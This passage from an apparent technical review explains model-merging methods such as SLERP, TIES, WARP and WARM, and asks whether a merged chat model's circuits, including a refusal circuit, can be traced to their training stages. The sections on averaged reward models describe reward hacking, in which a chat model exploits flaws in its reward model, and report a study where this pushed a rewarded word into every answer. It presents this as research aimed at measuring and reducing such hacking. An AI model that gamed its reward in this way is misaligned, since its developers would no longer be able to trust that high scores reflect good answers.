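Averaging nearly orthogonal task vectors shortens them. If two have the same length and form a right angle, their average is only 71% as long as either, so the merged model has moved less far from θ_0 than its parents did. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) avoids this by moving along an arc between the task vectors:

θ_slerp = θ_0 + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] τ_1 + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] τ_2

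Here Ω is the angle between the task vectors, and λ runs from 0 (only the first parent) to 1 (only the second). When λ = 0.5 and the task vectors are at right angles, each has a coefficient of about 0.71, compared with 0.5 in a plain average. If the parents' task vectors are equally long, the merged task vector has the same length.

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) compared SLERP with plain averaging on pairs of RL runs from Google's Gemma 7B model. The runs' task vectors were nearly orthogonal, which the researchers suspect is typical of RL because each model trains on its own outputs. SLERP gave higher rewards, but plain averaging kept the model's outputs closer to the SFT model's.

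Developers can apply SLERP to either the task vectors or the full weights, so the name alone in a technical report doesn't show which calculation they did. Ramé and colleagues also applied the formula to the full weights, and the result behaved much like a plain average. Fine-tuning changes a model so little that the parents' full weights point in almost the same direction, and at a very small angle the arc is practically a straight line. Each parent's change then has a coefficient close to 0.5, not the 0.71 a reader might assume.

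With SLERP on task vectors, every weight is still a blend of both parents. The coefficients also vary within the model, since Ramé and colleagues calculated a separate angle for each of its 28 layers. With more than two parents, they merged the first two and then added the others one at a time, setting λ to 1/3 for the third parent, 1/4 for the fourth and so on. These values would weight all parents equally in a linear average, but with SLERP the coefficients for three orthogonal task vectors of equal length are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50, so the parent added last counts for less. The researchers call this extension certainly suboptimal, though its results varied little between repeated experiments.

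### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, set out to fix two ways in which averaging loses information. A change that matters in one parent gets diluted if the other parents barely changed that weight, and opposite changes cancel. Their method has three steps, followed by scaling:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero.
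2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes across the parents and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: for each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have this sign.

The merged model is θ_0 + λ τ_m, where τ_m is the result of the third step.

For example, suppose a model has four weights. Parent A's task vector is (4, −1, 3, 0), parent B's is (−2, 3, 1, 0), and the developer keeps the two largest changes in each, with λ = 1.

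| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A's change | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Parent B's change | −2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A after trimming | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B after trimming | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | none |
| Change in the TIES model | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Where it comes from | A | B | A | neither |
| Change in a plain average | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

At the first weight, A's change of 4 outweighs B's −2, so the merge drops B's change. At the second, trimming has already removed A's change. At the third, both parents changed the weight in the same direction, but trimming removed B's change because it was too small, so the merged model takes A's value without averaging it with B's.

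Each of the three changed weights can be assigned to one parent here, which is impossible with the plain average, but neighbouring weights now come from different parents. A's weights 1 and 3 were trained alongside A's own weight 2, and the merged model has B's value there instead. So knowing which parent each weight came from doesn't establish where a circuit that uses all three came from.

TIES does not always give such a clean result. If B had raised the first weight by 2 instead of lowering it, the merge would have averaged 4 and 2, and the resulting 3 would combine changes from both parents. How often this happens depends on the settings. The standard recipe for developers without held-out data to tune on keeps the largest 20% of changes and sets λ to 1. If the two parents' largest changes fell in unrelated places, 64% of the weights would keep their value from θ_0, 32% would have a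 surviving change from one parent, and 4% would have one from both. Real parents probably overlap more, since they started from the same network and may have trained on similar data.

Yadav and colleagues found that reversing the signs of some of the largest 20% or 30% of a task vector's changes steadily reduced performance, while reversing the others had little effect. They also found conflicting signs between models fine-tuned on the same task, so a within-stage merge doesn't avoid these conflicts. On seven language tasks with T5-large, the specialists' mean score was 88.8%, compared with 59.6% for a plain average of their weights, 73.3% for task arithmetic and 76.9% for TIES.

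Methods called TIES can differ in detail. *SimMerge* (2026) uses a simplified rule for two parents. The rule keeps the larger value where the signs differ, and where they agree, it blends the two values if at least one is above a threshold. Applied to the task vectors in the table with equal shares and a threshold of 2, the rule gives (4, 3, 2, 0). The third weight, which came from A under standard TIES, is now a blend. The paper's formula is written for the models' weights rather than their task vectors, so a sign conflict means that one parent's weight is positive and the other's is negative. Such conflicts should be much rarer, because fine-tuning has to push a weight past zero to create one.

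Two other methods complicate assignment further. Fisher merging, which Yadav and colleagues used for comparison, gives each parent a separate share at every weight:

θ_merged = (F_1 θ_1 + … + F_k θ_k) / (F_1 + … + F_k)

F_i estimates how sensitive parent i's predictions are to the weight in question. One parent may supply nearly all of one weight and hardly any of the next, and there is no single number that describes its share of the model. RegMean, another of their comparisons, chooses each layer's weights so that the merged layer's outputs match the parents' outputs as closely as possible on sample inputs. For a layer with weight matrix W_i and sample inputs X_i in parent i, the solution is

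W_merged = (X_1ᵀX_1 + … + X_kᵀX_k)⁻¹ (X_1ᵀX_1 W_1 + … + X_kᵀX_k W_k).

The matrix products mix entries, so a single weight in the merged layer can depend on several different weights in each parent.

### How WARP combines three averages

Developers also chain these methods together. WARP, which the Gemma 2 report cites, uses a moving average, SLERP and linear interpolation during RL. The aim is to gain reward without letting the model forget what it learned earlier or exploit flaws in the reward model. RL methods usually pursue this with a penalty for moving away from a fixed model, called the anchor. For an answer y to a prompt x, the model receives

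reward(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_anchor(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the model gives the answer, π_anchor is the probability under the anchor, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The anchor is normally the SFT model, which holds the new model back throughout training.

One iteration of WARP, with two RL runs, looks like this:

```
           +--> RL run 1 --+
start -----+               +--> SLERP = merged model --+
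  |        +--> RL run 2 --+                           +--> INTERPOLATE = next start
  |                                                    |
  +----------------------------------------------------+
```

The first iteration starts from the SFT model. Each run uses an EMA of its own weights as the anchor, with μ = 0.01, so the anchor gradually follows the model and the penalty loosens. The EMA shapes the run's updates only through the loss, and its weights never enter the merged model, so a lineage graph should connect it with a dashed arrow.

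SLERP then combines the runs, which in the main experiments differed only in prompt order. Both parents have just been through RL, so this is a within-stage merge. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging four checkpoints from one run before the final step, but that didn't improve the results, so the benefit seems to require independent runs.

The last step interpolates back towards the start:

θ_next = (1 − η) θ_start + η θ_slerp

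The researchers usually set η to 0.3, which keeps 30% of the merged change. In the first iteration, this is the only merge in the model's history that averages across stages, since it combines an RL model with the SFT model. From the second iteration onward, the starting model is already a mixture of SFT and RL weights. The merge still counts as across-stage, but its parents no longer represent one stage each.

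Repeating the WARP procedure raised the model's preference score against Mistral's open model Mixtral from 0.13 after one iteration to 0.18 after three. The score then stayed about level. After the third iteration, the model scored 66.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 55.6% for Google's release of the same Gemma model.

WARP uses rewards to train the runs but not to set their shares in the merge. With two runs, λ is 0.5 even if one earned a higher reward. People sometimes describe WARP as reward-weighted averaging, but that fits only loosely.

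An earlier method, rewarded soups, comes closer to that description. Ramé was also the first author of that 2023 work. In a rewarded soup, each parent trains on a different reward, and the merged model is

θ = λ_1 θ_1 + … + λ_k θ_k

with coefficients that add up to 1 and follow how much the user cares about each reward. A user who wants mostly helpfulness and a little brevity might give 0.8 to the parent that trained for helpfulness and 0.2 to the one that trained for brevity. The coefficients record a preference. They don't measure how much of the final model's behaviour each parent explains, and a parent with a share of 0.2 could still account for most of a particular habit.

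WARP can also combine runs with different rewards. Ramé and colleagues merged an ordinary run with one whose reward included a small penalty for each additional token. The merged model was less prone to long answers and had a better balance between reward and closeness to the SFT model. In a merge like this, "RL" covers two kinds of training with partly opposite effects on answer length.

### Averaged reward models

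Developers can average the reward model as well as the chat model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, start several reward models from the same SFT model, each with a small added layer that outputs a score. They fine-tune all of them on the same human or AI preferences with different data orders and settings, then take a plain average:

φ_WARM = (φ_1 + … + φ_M) / M

where φ_i is the complete set of weights of reward model i. The purpose is to make reward hacking harder, in which the chat model earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws. Some of those flaws come from memorizing wrong labels in the preference data, and separate runs memorize them in different ways, so averaging weakens these flaws. On a summarization task, a model trained with the averaged reward beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a separate preference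 model.

The WARM experiments also include a variant called Baklava, in which the reward models start from different checkpoints from one SFT run. Their shared ancestor is then the pre-trained model or an early SFT checkpoint. A task vector measured from that ancestor would include some SFT as well as the reward training, so even a single parent's change can't be attributed to one stage.

Averaging can't remove a flaw that all the reward models share. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested this with a chat model they had trained to use the word "AI" mostly in its better answers, so the preference data favoured the word as well as quality. When they ran RL with an averaged reward model, the share of answers containing "AI" rose to 100%. With two other kinds of reward model designed to resist hacking, the share peaked at 59% and 67%, though the answers also improved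 less.

As in Llama 3, the averaged reward model affects the chat model only through training. If one of the averaged reward models had a quirk that vanished in the average, the chat model won't have learned to exploit it, and there will be no sign in the chat model's weights that the quirk existed.

### A parent's share depends on the bookkeeping

Summarizing a merge by giving each parent a percentage is misleading when one parent descends from another, because the descendant already contains the ancestor's weights. The percentages cause little confusion for a plain average of unrelated runs.

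WARP is a good example. Let S be the SFT model, and let M_1, M_2 and M_3 be the models that SLERP produces in three successive iterations. With η = 0.3, the starting points for the next iterations are

θ_1 = 0.7 S + 0.3 M_1

θ_2 = 0.7 θ_1 + 0.3 M_2 = 0.49 S + 0.21 M_1 + 0.3 M_2

θ_3 = 0.7 θ_2 + 0.3 M_3 = 0.343 S + 0.147 M_1 + 0.21 M_2 + 0.3 M_3.

Here θ_1, θ_2 and θ_3 are the results of the three iterations, not separate parents. By this calculation, the final model is about one-third SFT, and the third iteration counts for twice as much as the first.

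The same weights can also be written as a sum of updates. Let U_1 = M_1 − S, U_2 = M_2 − θ_1 and U_3 = M_3 − θ_2 be the changes that each iteration made to its own starting point. Then

θ_3 = S + 0.3 U_1 + 0.3 U_2 + 0.3 U_3.

Now the SFT model appears in full, and all three iterations count equally. Both equations are exact and describe the same numbers. Ramé and colleagues similarly compare η to a learning rate, which scales each update to the model.

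The choice of final step also changes the shares. In the paper's formal description of the algorithm, the developer produces the released model by interpolating between the last merged model and the original SFT model, rather than the last starting point. The result is 0.7 S + 0.3 M_3. M_1 and M_2 don't appear in this formula, but M_3 derives from θ_2, which contained parts of both, so in terms of updates the released model is S + 0.09 U_1 + 0.09 U_2 + 0.3 U_3.

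| Final interpolation | Counting | SFT | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the last starting point | Models | 0.343 | 0.147 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Towards the last starting point | Updates | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Towards the SFT model | Models | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Towards the SFT model | Updates | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

Ramé and colleagues found that interpolating towards either model gave a similar trade-off between reward and closeness to the SFT model. Someone who looked only at each model's share of the merge would conclude that the first two iterations contributed 36% of the weights in one case and nothing in the other.

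The starting checkpoint's share of a merged model can be negative, even though pre-training did not contribute a negative amount to it. With task arithmetic's usual default of λ = 0.4 and eight parents, the merged model is θ_0 plus 0.4 of each task vector, which equals 0.4 of each parent minus 2.2 of θ_0. SLERP with two orthogonal task vectors similarly gives 0.71 of each parent minus 0.41 of their starting checkpoint.

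For stage attribution, counting updates usually makes more sense, because a stage is a period of training and an update is the change in weights it produced. A claim such as "RL has a share of one half" should still name the checkpoint that the change is measured from.

Even with the right coefficients, deleting 0.3 U_1 from the sum doesn't give the model that WARP would have produced without its first iteration. The second iteration would have started from the SFT model, and its runs would have generated different answers and received different rewards, so U_2 and U_3 would have been different too.

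## What averaging does to a circuit

Averaging treats each weight separately, but a circuit depends on weights multiplied together. One component writes a signal into the model's activations, a later component reads it, and the strength of the connection is the writing weight times the reading weight. The product of the averaged weights usually differs from the average of the parents' products, so a merged model's circuit is rarely the exact average of its parents' circuits. It can also connect a writing component from one parent to a reading component from another, a combination that no training run produced.

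*Superpose Singular Features for Model Merging* (Qiu, Wu and Yao, 2025) describes how whole weight matrices read and write features. A matrix reads features by measuring how closely the incoming activations match each of its rows, and it writes new features as weighted sums of its columns. Ideally, a merged matrix would respond to each parent's features exactly as that parent did, but the parents together generally impose more conditions than one matrix can satisfy.

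### One circuit becomes four products

The simplest circuit has one writing weight w and one reading weight r, and it turns an input x into w r x. When a developer averages parents A and B with equal shares, the strength of the merged circuit is

[(w_A + w_B) / 2] × [(r_A + r_B) / 2] = ¼ (w_A r_A + w_B r_B + w_A r_B + w_B r_A).

The products w_A r_A and w_B r_B are the parents' own circuits, and each now counts for a quarter instead of a half. The products w_A r_B and w_B r_A pair one parent's writing weight with the other's reading weight, and neither combination was tested during training.

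Subtracting the average of the parents' circuits shows how far the merge departs from it:

merged circuit − average circuit = −¼ (w_A − w_B)(r_A − r_B).

The merged circuit's strength equals the average of its parents' strengths only if the parents have the same writing weight or the same reading weight. The merged circuit is weaker than that average if one parent has the larger value of both weights, and stronger if each parent has the larger value of one.

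Averaging distorts a circuit more when the circuit is longer or the merge has more parents. With k parents and a path of n weights, the merged path is an average of kⁿ products, only k of which take all their weights from a single parent. If one parent has the path and the others have zeros in its place, the merged path has 1/kⁿ of its original strength, which is a sixteenth for four parents and two weights.

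### Two histories with the same merged weights

Suppose one component of a chat model writes a signal when a request is harmful, and a later component reads this signal and starts a refusal. The table gives the writing and reading weights for two possible pairs of parents. In the "inherited" history, parent A has the whole circuit and parent B has none of it. In the "assembled" history, A can only write the signal and B can only read it.

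| | Inherited | Assembled |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A's weights (writing, reading) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Parent B's weights (writing, reading) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Strength of A's circuit | 4 | 0 |
| Strength of B's circuit | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two circuits | 2 | 0 |
| Merged weights | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Strength of the merged circuit | 1 | 1 |

The merged models are identical, so no probe, sparse autoencoder or patching experiment can reveal which history occurred. Knowing the starting checkpoint doesn't help either, since both pairs of parents could have started from (0, 0). Many other pairs also average to (1, 1). If both parents had weights of (1, 1), each already had the circuit. If they had (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the connection in each has a strength of −3 and works against refusal.

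The two histories lead to different attributions. If A is an SFT model and B is an RL model, the inherited circuit came from SFT and the merge diluted it. The assembled circuit needed a contribution from each parent, so testing the parents separately would reveal no working refusal circuit in either.

The example assumes that the developer takes a plain, equal average and that nothing non-linear happens between the two weights. It also assumes that both parents use the same component for the same job, and that the rest of the network is identical in both and doesn't compensate for the change. It leaves out normalization layers, which in real models rescale activations and can partly restore a weakened signal. The example proves that a merged model's history can't always be determined from its weights. It doesn't show how often merging assembles a circuit from parts, which depends on how real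 parents differ.

### Thresholds can erase a feature or create one

Many units in a network output zero until their input is strong enough. Suppose the refusal component outputs the amount by which its signal exceeds 1.5, and zero otherwise. In the inherited history, parent A's signal of 4 gives an output of 2.5, so parent A refuses. The merged model's signal is only 1, so its output is zero and it doesn't refuse, even though the parents' outputs average 1.25.

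With a threshold of 0.5, the merged component outputs 0.5 in both histories. This behaviour is new in the assembled history, where the component was inactive in both parents. The threshold is usually trained too, so if the parents' thresholds differ, the merge also averages them.

A feature that vanishes this way may still be in the weights. If a more blatantly harmful request doubles the input, the merged signal rises to 2 and crosses the threshold of 1.5. A researcher who tried only milder requests would wrongly conclude that the merge had removed the circuit.

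### Parents that move little have nearly additive effects

The parents in the example differ by as much as the weights themselves, which is unusual for fine-tuned models. The gap between the merged circuit and the average circuit depends only on how far apart the parents are, so it shrinks quickly when both parents stay close to their starting point.

Suppose pre-training had already built the refusal circuit with weights (10, 10), for a strength of 100. Parent A raises both weights to 10.2 and parent B leaves them alone, so their circuits have strengths of 104.04 and 100, which average 102.02. The merged weights are (10.1, 10.1), for a strength of 102.01. If instead A raised only the writing weight to 10.2 and B only the reading weight, each parent would have a strength of 102, and the merged strength would again be 102.01. In both cases the merged strength is within 0.01 of the parents'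 average, while fine-tuning changed the parents' strengths by about 2 on average.

This is a good reply to the worry that averaging routinely creates or destroys circuits, but it doesn't recover the history. The merged weights are still identical in the two cases, even though parent A produced the whole increase in one and the parents contributed equally in the other.

The reply also holds better for some mechanisms than for others. When post-training amplifies heads that pre-training built, as with caving to a hint, the starting weights are large compared with the changes, so the effects of the parents' changes nearly add. When post-training builds a connection almost from nothing, as Reblitz-Richardson concluded for refusal, the starting strength is close to zero, so the products of the parents' changes matter much more.

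The best direct evidence for near-additivity comes from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*. They took pairs of models that started from one pre-trained checkpoint and were fine-tuned on different tasks, then compared the activations of the merged model with a mixture of the parents' activations. At each layer they found that

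f(α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B) ≈ α f(θ_A) + (1 − α) f(θ_B),

where f stands for the layer's activations on a given input and α is parent A's share. They call this cross-task linearity. The merged activations pointed in almost the same direction as the mixture and had almost the same length. The measurements come after each layer's non-linear step, so they cover the effect of thresholds as well.

Pre-training seems to make this possible. In small image classifiers, the match improved as pre-training increased from 0 to 20 epochs. It also improved when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data, but the length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the parents' tasks mattered less. The experiments used image models and T5 language models, all much smaller than a production chat model.

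A close match across a whole layer can also hide the loss of one feature. Suppose a refusal feature accounts for 1% of the squared length of the predicted activations, and the merge removes it while leaving everything else exactly as predicted. The cosine similarity between the actual and predicted activations would still be 0.995. Anyone using cross-task linearity to defend an attribution should therefore test it on the feature in question.

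Fine-tuning isn't fully linear either. In their tutorial *Model Merging*, Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone ask whether task vectors work because fine-tuning is inherently linear, and answer "Not really!" They cite *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), in which task vectors combined better when fine-tuning was forced to be linear. Forcing it would not have helped if ordinary fine-tuning were already linear.

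That paper instead explains successful merges by weight disentanglement, in which the merged model's output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each task vector. This condition is weaker than linearity because two weights that the same parent changed may still multiply each other, as long as one parent's changes don't interact with another's. It is more useful for tracing a circuit because it directly rules out assembled circuits.

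### Linear mode connectivity and its limits

Researchers often explain why merging works with linear mode connectivity. Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) stays about the same all along the straight line between their weights:

L(α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B) ≈ L(θ_A) ≈ L(θ_B) for every α from 0 to 1.

A plain average of two parents is the midpoint of this line, so connectivity predicts that the average will perform about as well as they do.

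Connectivity also explains why the parents of a model soup need a shared starting point. Raffel and colleagues describe experiments from 2019 in which researchers trained a network, copied it, and continued training the copies with different random noise. If the network had trained long enough before it was copied, the copies were linearly connected at the end.

Networks trained separately from scratch usually aren't connected, partly because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. The unit that detects harmful requests could be the 5th in one network and the 90th in another, so averaging would blend it with an unrelated unit. Reordering the units to match before averaging can make such networks connected. The parents of a chat model usually share a base model, so their units already roughly match.

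A circuit can change along the line between two parents even when the loss stays low. Suppose parent A computes its refusal signal through one unit, with an input weight and an output weight of 2, and parent B does the same through a different unit. Each parent's signal is 2 × 2 = 4. In their average, both units have input and output weights of 1, so the total signal is 1 + 1 = 2, the lowest on the line. If a model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 1.5, every model on the line refuses the same requests, so the error rate is constant. Yet the circuit uses one unit at either end of the line and two everywhere in between.

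Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied how models with different mechanisms connect. They added small boxes to ordinary photographs, placing each box according to the correct label, and trained some image classifiers on photographs with the boxes and others on photographs without them. The models trained with the boxes came to rely on them, and did much worse when the researchers moved the boxes at random. The researchers could still join the two kinds of model by a simple curved path with low loss, but not by a straight line, even after reordering the units.

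They conclude that if two models aren't linearly connected, even after allowing for reordering, they must use different mechanisms. This doesn't imply that linearly connected models use the same circuits. The paper's definition of a mechanism is also coarser than a circuit, since two models count as similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unaffected. The two refusing parents above would count as similar even though they use different units.

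Their work also gives the additive view some support. Ordinary fine-tuning usually produces a model that is linearly connected to the pre-trained one, and it can leave the old mechanism in place. A classifier that learned to rely on the boxes may still rely on them after fine-tuning on clean images. Parents with the same base model are therefore likely to share many mechanisms, and averaging does little damage to the circuits they share.

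### How much of the network RL changes

Whether the parents' effects add depends on how far training moves their weights, and RL moves them little. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, in which they include DPO and similar methods, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-weight version.

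The changes are sparse but spread across nearly every weight matrix. In the four models that the researchers checked, the changes to each matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. A low rank would have meant that the changes acted along only a few directions. Someone tracing a circuit therefore can't exclude most layers by assuming that RL left them unchanged.

Separate runs tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, 60.5% of the weights that one run changed also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They also compared a DPO run with a run of PRIME, an online RL method, that started from the same SFT checkpoint but used different data and a different seed. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59.1% also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. A plain average would blend the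 two runs' changes at all of these weights.

Merging can produce an assembled circuit even when the parents' task vectors have low overlap. In the assembled history above, the parents change different weights, so their task vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are at right angles. Low overlap makes it easier to tell which parent moved a given weight, but it doesn't show whether the circuit needs both parents' changes.

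SFT and RL seem to change different numbers of weights mostly because of their training data. Few weights change when the model learns from answers close to what it would already write. SFT on a model's own filtered answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. So a label such as "SFT" or "DPO" on a lineage graph is a poor guide to how far apart the parents are.

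Whether a weight counts as unchanged also depends on the precision of the number format. Models commonly store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds small changes away, while the training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the two during RL on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. In a typical step, over 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed, but only about 0.6% of the BF16 weights did. Five versions of RL gave almost the same figures. These figures are per step, so they aren't comparable with Mukherjee and colleagues' totals for a whole run.

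According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to show up in BF16. The learning rate therefore largely determines how sparse the changes look, and RL usually needs a low one to stay stable. The 32-bit copy of the weights keeps accumulating the small changes, so a weight can appear unchanged for many steps and then change.

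RL still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT under a more careful count. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a measure designed for BF16 and reports that RL leaves 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. The range for RL is wide, so any particular run may not have been sparse.

For a merge, the small size of the changes matters more than their sparsity because it keeps the products of the parents' changes small. Rounding can also remove part of a parent's contribution. If one of four parents differs from the others by one BF16 step at some weight, the average moves by a quarter of a step, and saving the merged model in BF16 rounds that change away.

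### Do RL-trained parents merge well?

If small changes made effects additive, RL-trained parents should merge better than SFT-trained ones. Two papers from 2026 tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, ran the more controlled comparison. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and trained separate models for five tasks (mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking), once with SFT and once with RL. They then merged the models in pairs and measured how much of its own score each one lost. The losses, averaged across the five tasks, were:

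| Merging method | SFT-trained parents | RL-trained parents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 22% | 17% |
| TIES | 19% | 7.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 18% | 8.3% |

RL-trained parents also lost less with two other RL algorithms, and with base models of 3 and 24 billion weights.

These losses combine dilution with interference between the parents. A plain average halves each parent's task vector, so the score can fall even if the parents don't interfere at all. This dilution may explain why the logic-puzzle model lost 56% of its score under plain averaging even with RL, but only 24% under TIES, which avoids much of it.

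To isolate interference, Ren and colleagues moved a model's weights away from their trained values, either towards a merge with another model or in a random direction. Random changes of the same size did little harm to SFT-trained or RL-trained models. Moving towards the merge hurt the SFT-trained models but left the RL-trained ones nearly unaffected, so the damage to the SFT-trained models depended on what the other model had learned.

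The lengths of the task vectors help explain this. The SFT task vectors had lengths of 6.50 for mathematics and 7.75 for code, while the RL ones had lengths of 0.78 and 0.71. Terms that multiply a change from one parent by a change from the other should scale with the product of the two lengths. If the changes were otherwise alike, these terms would be about 90 times smaller for the RL pair, while each parent's own effect would be only about 8 to 11 times smaller. Training a model by SFT on its own answers gave a length of 2.36 for mathematics, which suggests that much of the difference again comes from the data.

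Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparsity Curse* that RL-trained models merge badly. They used public models that other teams had trained with RL on checkable problems, mostly mathematics. Two 7-billion-weight models scored 72.54% and 80.06% on the MATH test, but their plain average scored 63.02%, lower than the 71.48% of the model both had started from. If averaging only diluted the parents' changes, the merged model would be expected to score somewhere between the starting model and its parents, so the lower score suggests that the changes interfered with each other.

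The clearest loss came from merging a mathematics model with a coding model, each with about 1.5 billion weights. On HumanEval, a programming test, the parents scored 32.92% and 36.58%, and their average scored 15.24%. Only 1.92% of the weights had changed in opposite directions, so counting weights with conflicting signs, as TIES does, would have given little reason to expect this loss.

The comparison with SFT is less convincing. Merging a 7-billion-weight SFT pair raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.80% and 86.17% to 94.16%. But a smaller SFT pair scored 45.34% on MATH after merging, below the parents' mean of 49.01%. The paper also lists the same two scores, 55.64% and 47.34%, for the plain averages of two different RL pairs, so at least one entry is probably a mistake.

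Wu and colleagues blame the sparsity of RL's changes and the fact that the changes from separate runs are nearly orthogonal. That explanation can't be complete, because Ren and colleagues' RL runs made similarly sparse changes, to between 20.7% and 25.0% of the weights, and those models merged well. Ramé and colleagues also found nearly orthogonal task vectors in the WARP experiments, where merging raised the reward.

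The parents' histories are a more likely reason for the disagreement. Ren and colleagues trained every model under one set-up, and their RL task vectors were short. Wu and colleagues merged models from separate teams that had used different data, algorithms and amounts of training. A developer such as Meta or Google that merges its own parallel runs is closer to Ren and colleagues' case, though neither the Llama 3 report nor the Gemma 2 report gives the distances between parents. Both groups measured test scores rather than circuits, and a merged model could score well while using different circuits from its parents'.

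### Checkpoints from one run, and parents that drift apart

Checkpoints from late in a single run are probably the safest to average, because much of the difference between them is back-and-forth movement that averaging removes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Extra-Merge*, using pre-training runs of models with up to 2 billion weights. The average of two neighbouring checkpoints had a lower loss than either one, which suggests that training was bouncing between the walls of a valley in the loss. Along the line from one average of eight checkpoints to the next, the loss fell steadily.

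They also report that these averages lie almost on a straight line, with over 94% of the variance among five consecutive averages along one direction. This is weaker evidence of a real direction than it seems, because the step from one average to the next is the mean of eight raw steps, seven of which also count towards the following step. Even if the raw weights moved at random, this overlap alone would put about 96% of the variance on one line. The researchers have better evidence that the direction is real: they lowered the loss again by moving the weights further along it, without any training.

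Averaging within a run works less well when the checkpoints are far apart. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team averaged checkpoints from a model with 13 billion weights, of which it uses 1.3 billion for each token. After 204 billion tokens of training, averages of checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the unmerged model. The team attributes this to unstable weights from early in the run. Later, as the weights stabilized, the spacing mattered less and averaging more checkpoints helped.

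Something similar happens when specialist models train for longer. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, fine-tuned one copy of the small language model GPT-2 on mathematics and another on code. At intervals they combined the two and tested the result on problems that needed both skills. The combined model improved at first, then slowly got worse, even though each specialist kept improving at its own subject. Over the same period, the specialists' activations became less alike. Mixing some pre-training data into the fine-tuning didn't help.

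This experiment tests weight averaging only indirectly, because Pari and colleagues blended the two specialists' outputs at each layer instead of their weights. They also trained only the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Blending outputs avoids mixed products within a layer but not between layers, because the mathematics model's next layer still reads a signal that the code model partly wrote. The decline therefore fits the four-product account, in which reading and writing weights from different parents stop matching as the parents diverge.

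It fits less well with what Zhou, Chen and colleagues found, which is that the length of fine-tuning hardly affected linearity. They tested small image classifiers fine-tuned for at most 20 epochs, so language models may drift further. For a chat model, it would help to know the distance between the parents before relying on either result, but only someone with the parents' weights can measure it.

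## What has been measured inside merged models

Most research on merging reports only test scores. A few studies have examined how merging changes a model's features or representations. None of them used the parent models of Llama 3 or Gemma 2, which Meta and Google have not released. The researchers trained their own parent models or used public ones, so they could examine every model in the lineage graph.

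### Features in a one-layer merge

The most direct study, and also the smallest, is Horn and Elliott (2024), *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*. They trained a one-layer transformer language model on equal amounts of English text and Python code, about 336 million tokens in all. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and another on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Then they merged the two copies with SLERP.

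```
               +--> Lua model -------+
base model ----+                     +--> SLERP = merged model
               +--> stories model ---+
```

Horn and Elliott measured next-token accuracy at points along the arc from the Lua model to the stories model. They chose the point 58% of the way along, where the merge handled both kinds of text equally well. Its accuracy there was 20% lower than each parent's in that parent's own domain, and about 20% higher than the base model's. They also tried other merging methods, including TIES, but none worked as well.

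To find features, they trained a separate SAE on each of the four models. Each SAE took the 1,024 activations inside the model's MLP as input and had a dictionary of 16,384 features, 16 times the number of inputs. To match features between two models, they recorded each feature's activations over 3 million tokens. A feature counted as persisting if its activations correlated above 80% with those of some feature in the other model. A feature with no such match in the earlier model counted as emerging, and one with no match in the later model counted as disappearing. They chose the 80% threshold after inspecting pairs of features by hand.

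In the merged model, 1,210 features matched a feature in one of the parents. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 had emerged in fine-tuning. A researcher would like to attribute a chat model's features in the same way, assigning each one to a training step and following it through the merge.

A feature for variable assignment appeared in all four models, with a mean correlation of 85.1% between them. A feature for exception handling in Python counted as disappearing because its closest counterpart in the Lua model correlated with it at only 40.8%. This makes sense, since Lua has no equivalent of Python's "except" keyword. Among the features that passed from the base model through the Lua model into the merge, 20% tracked punctuation and 5% tracked formatting such as indentation.

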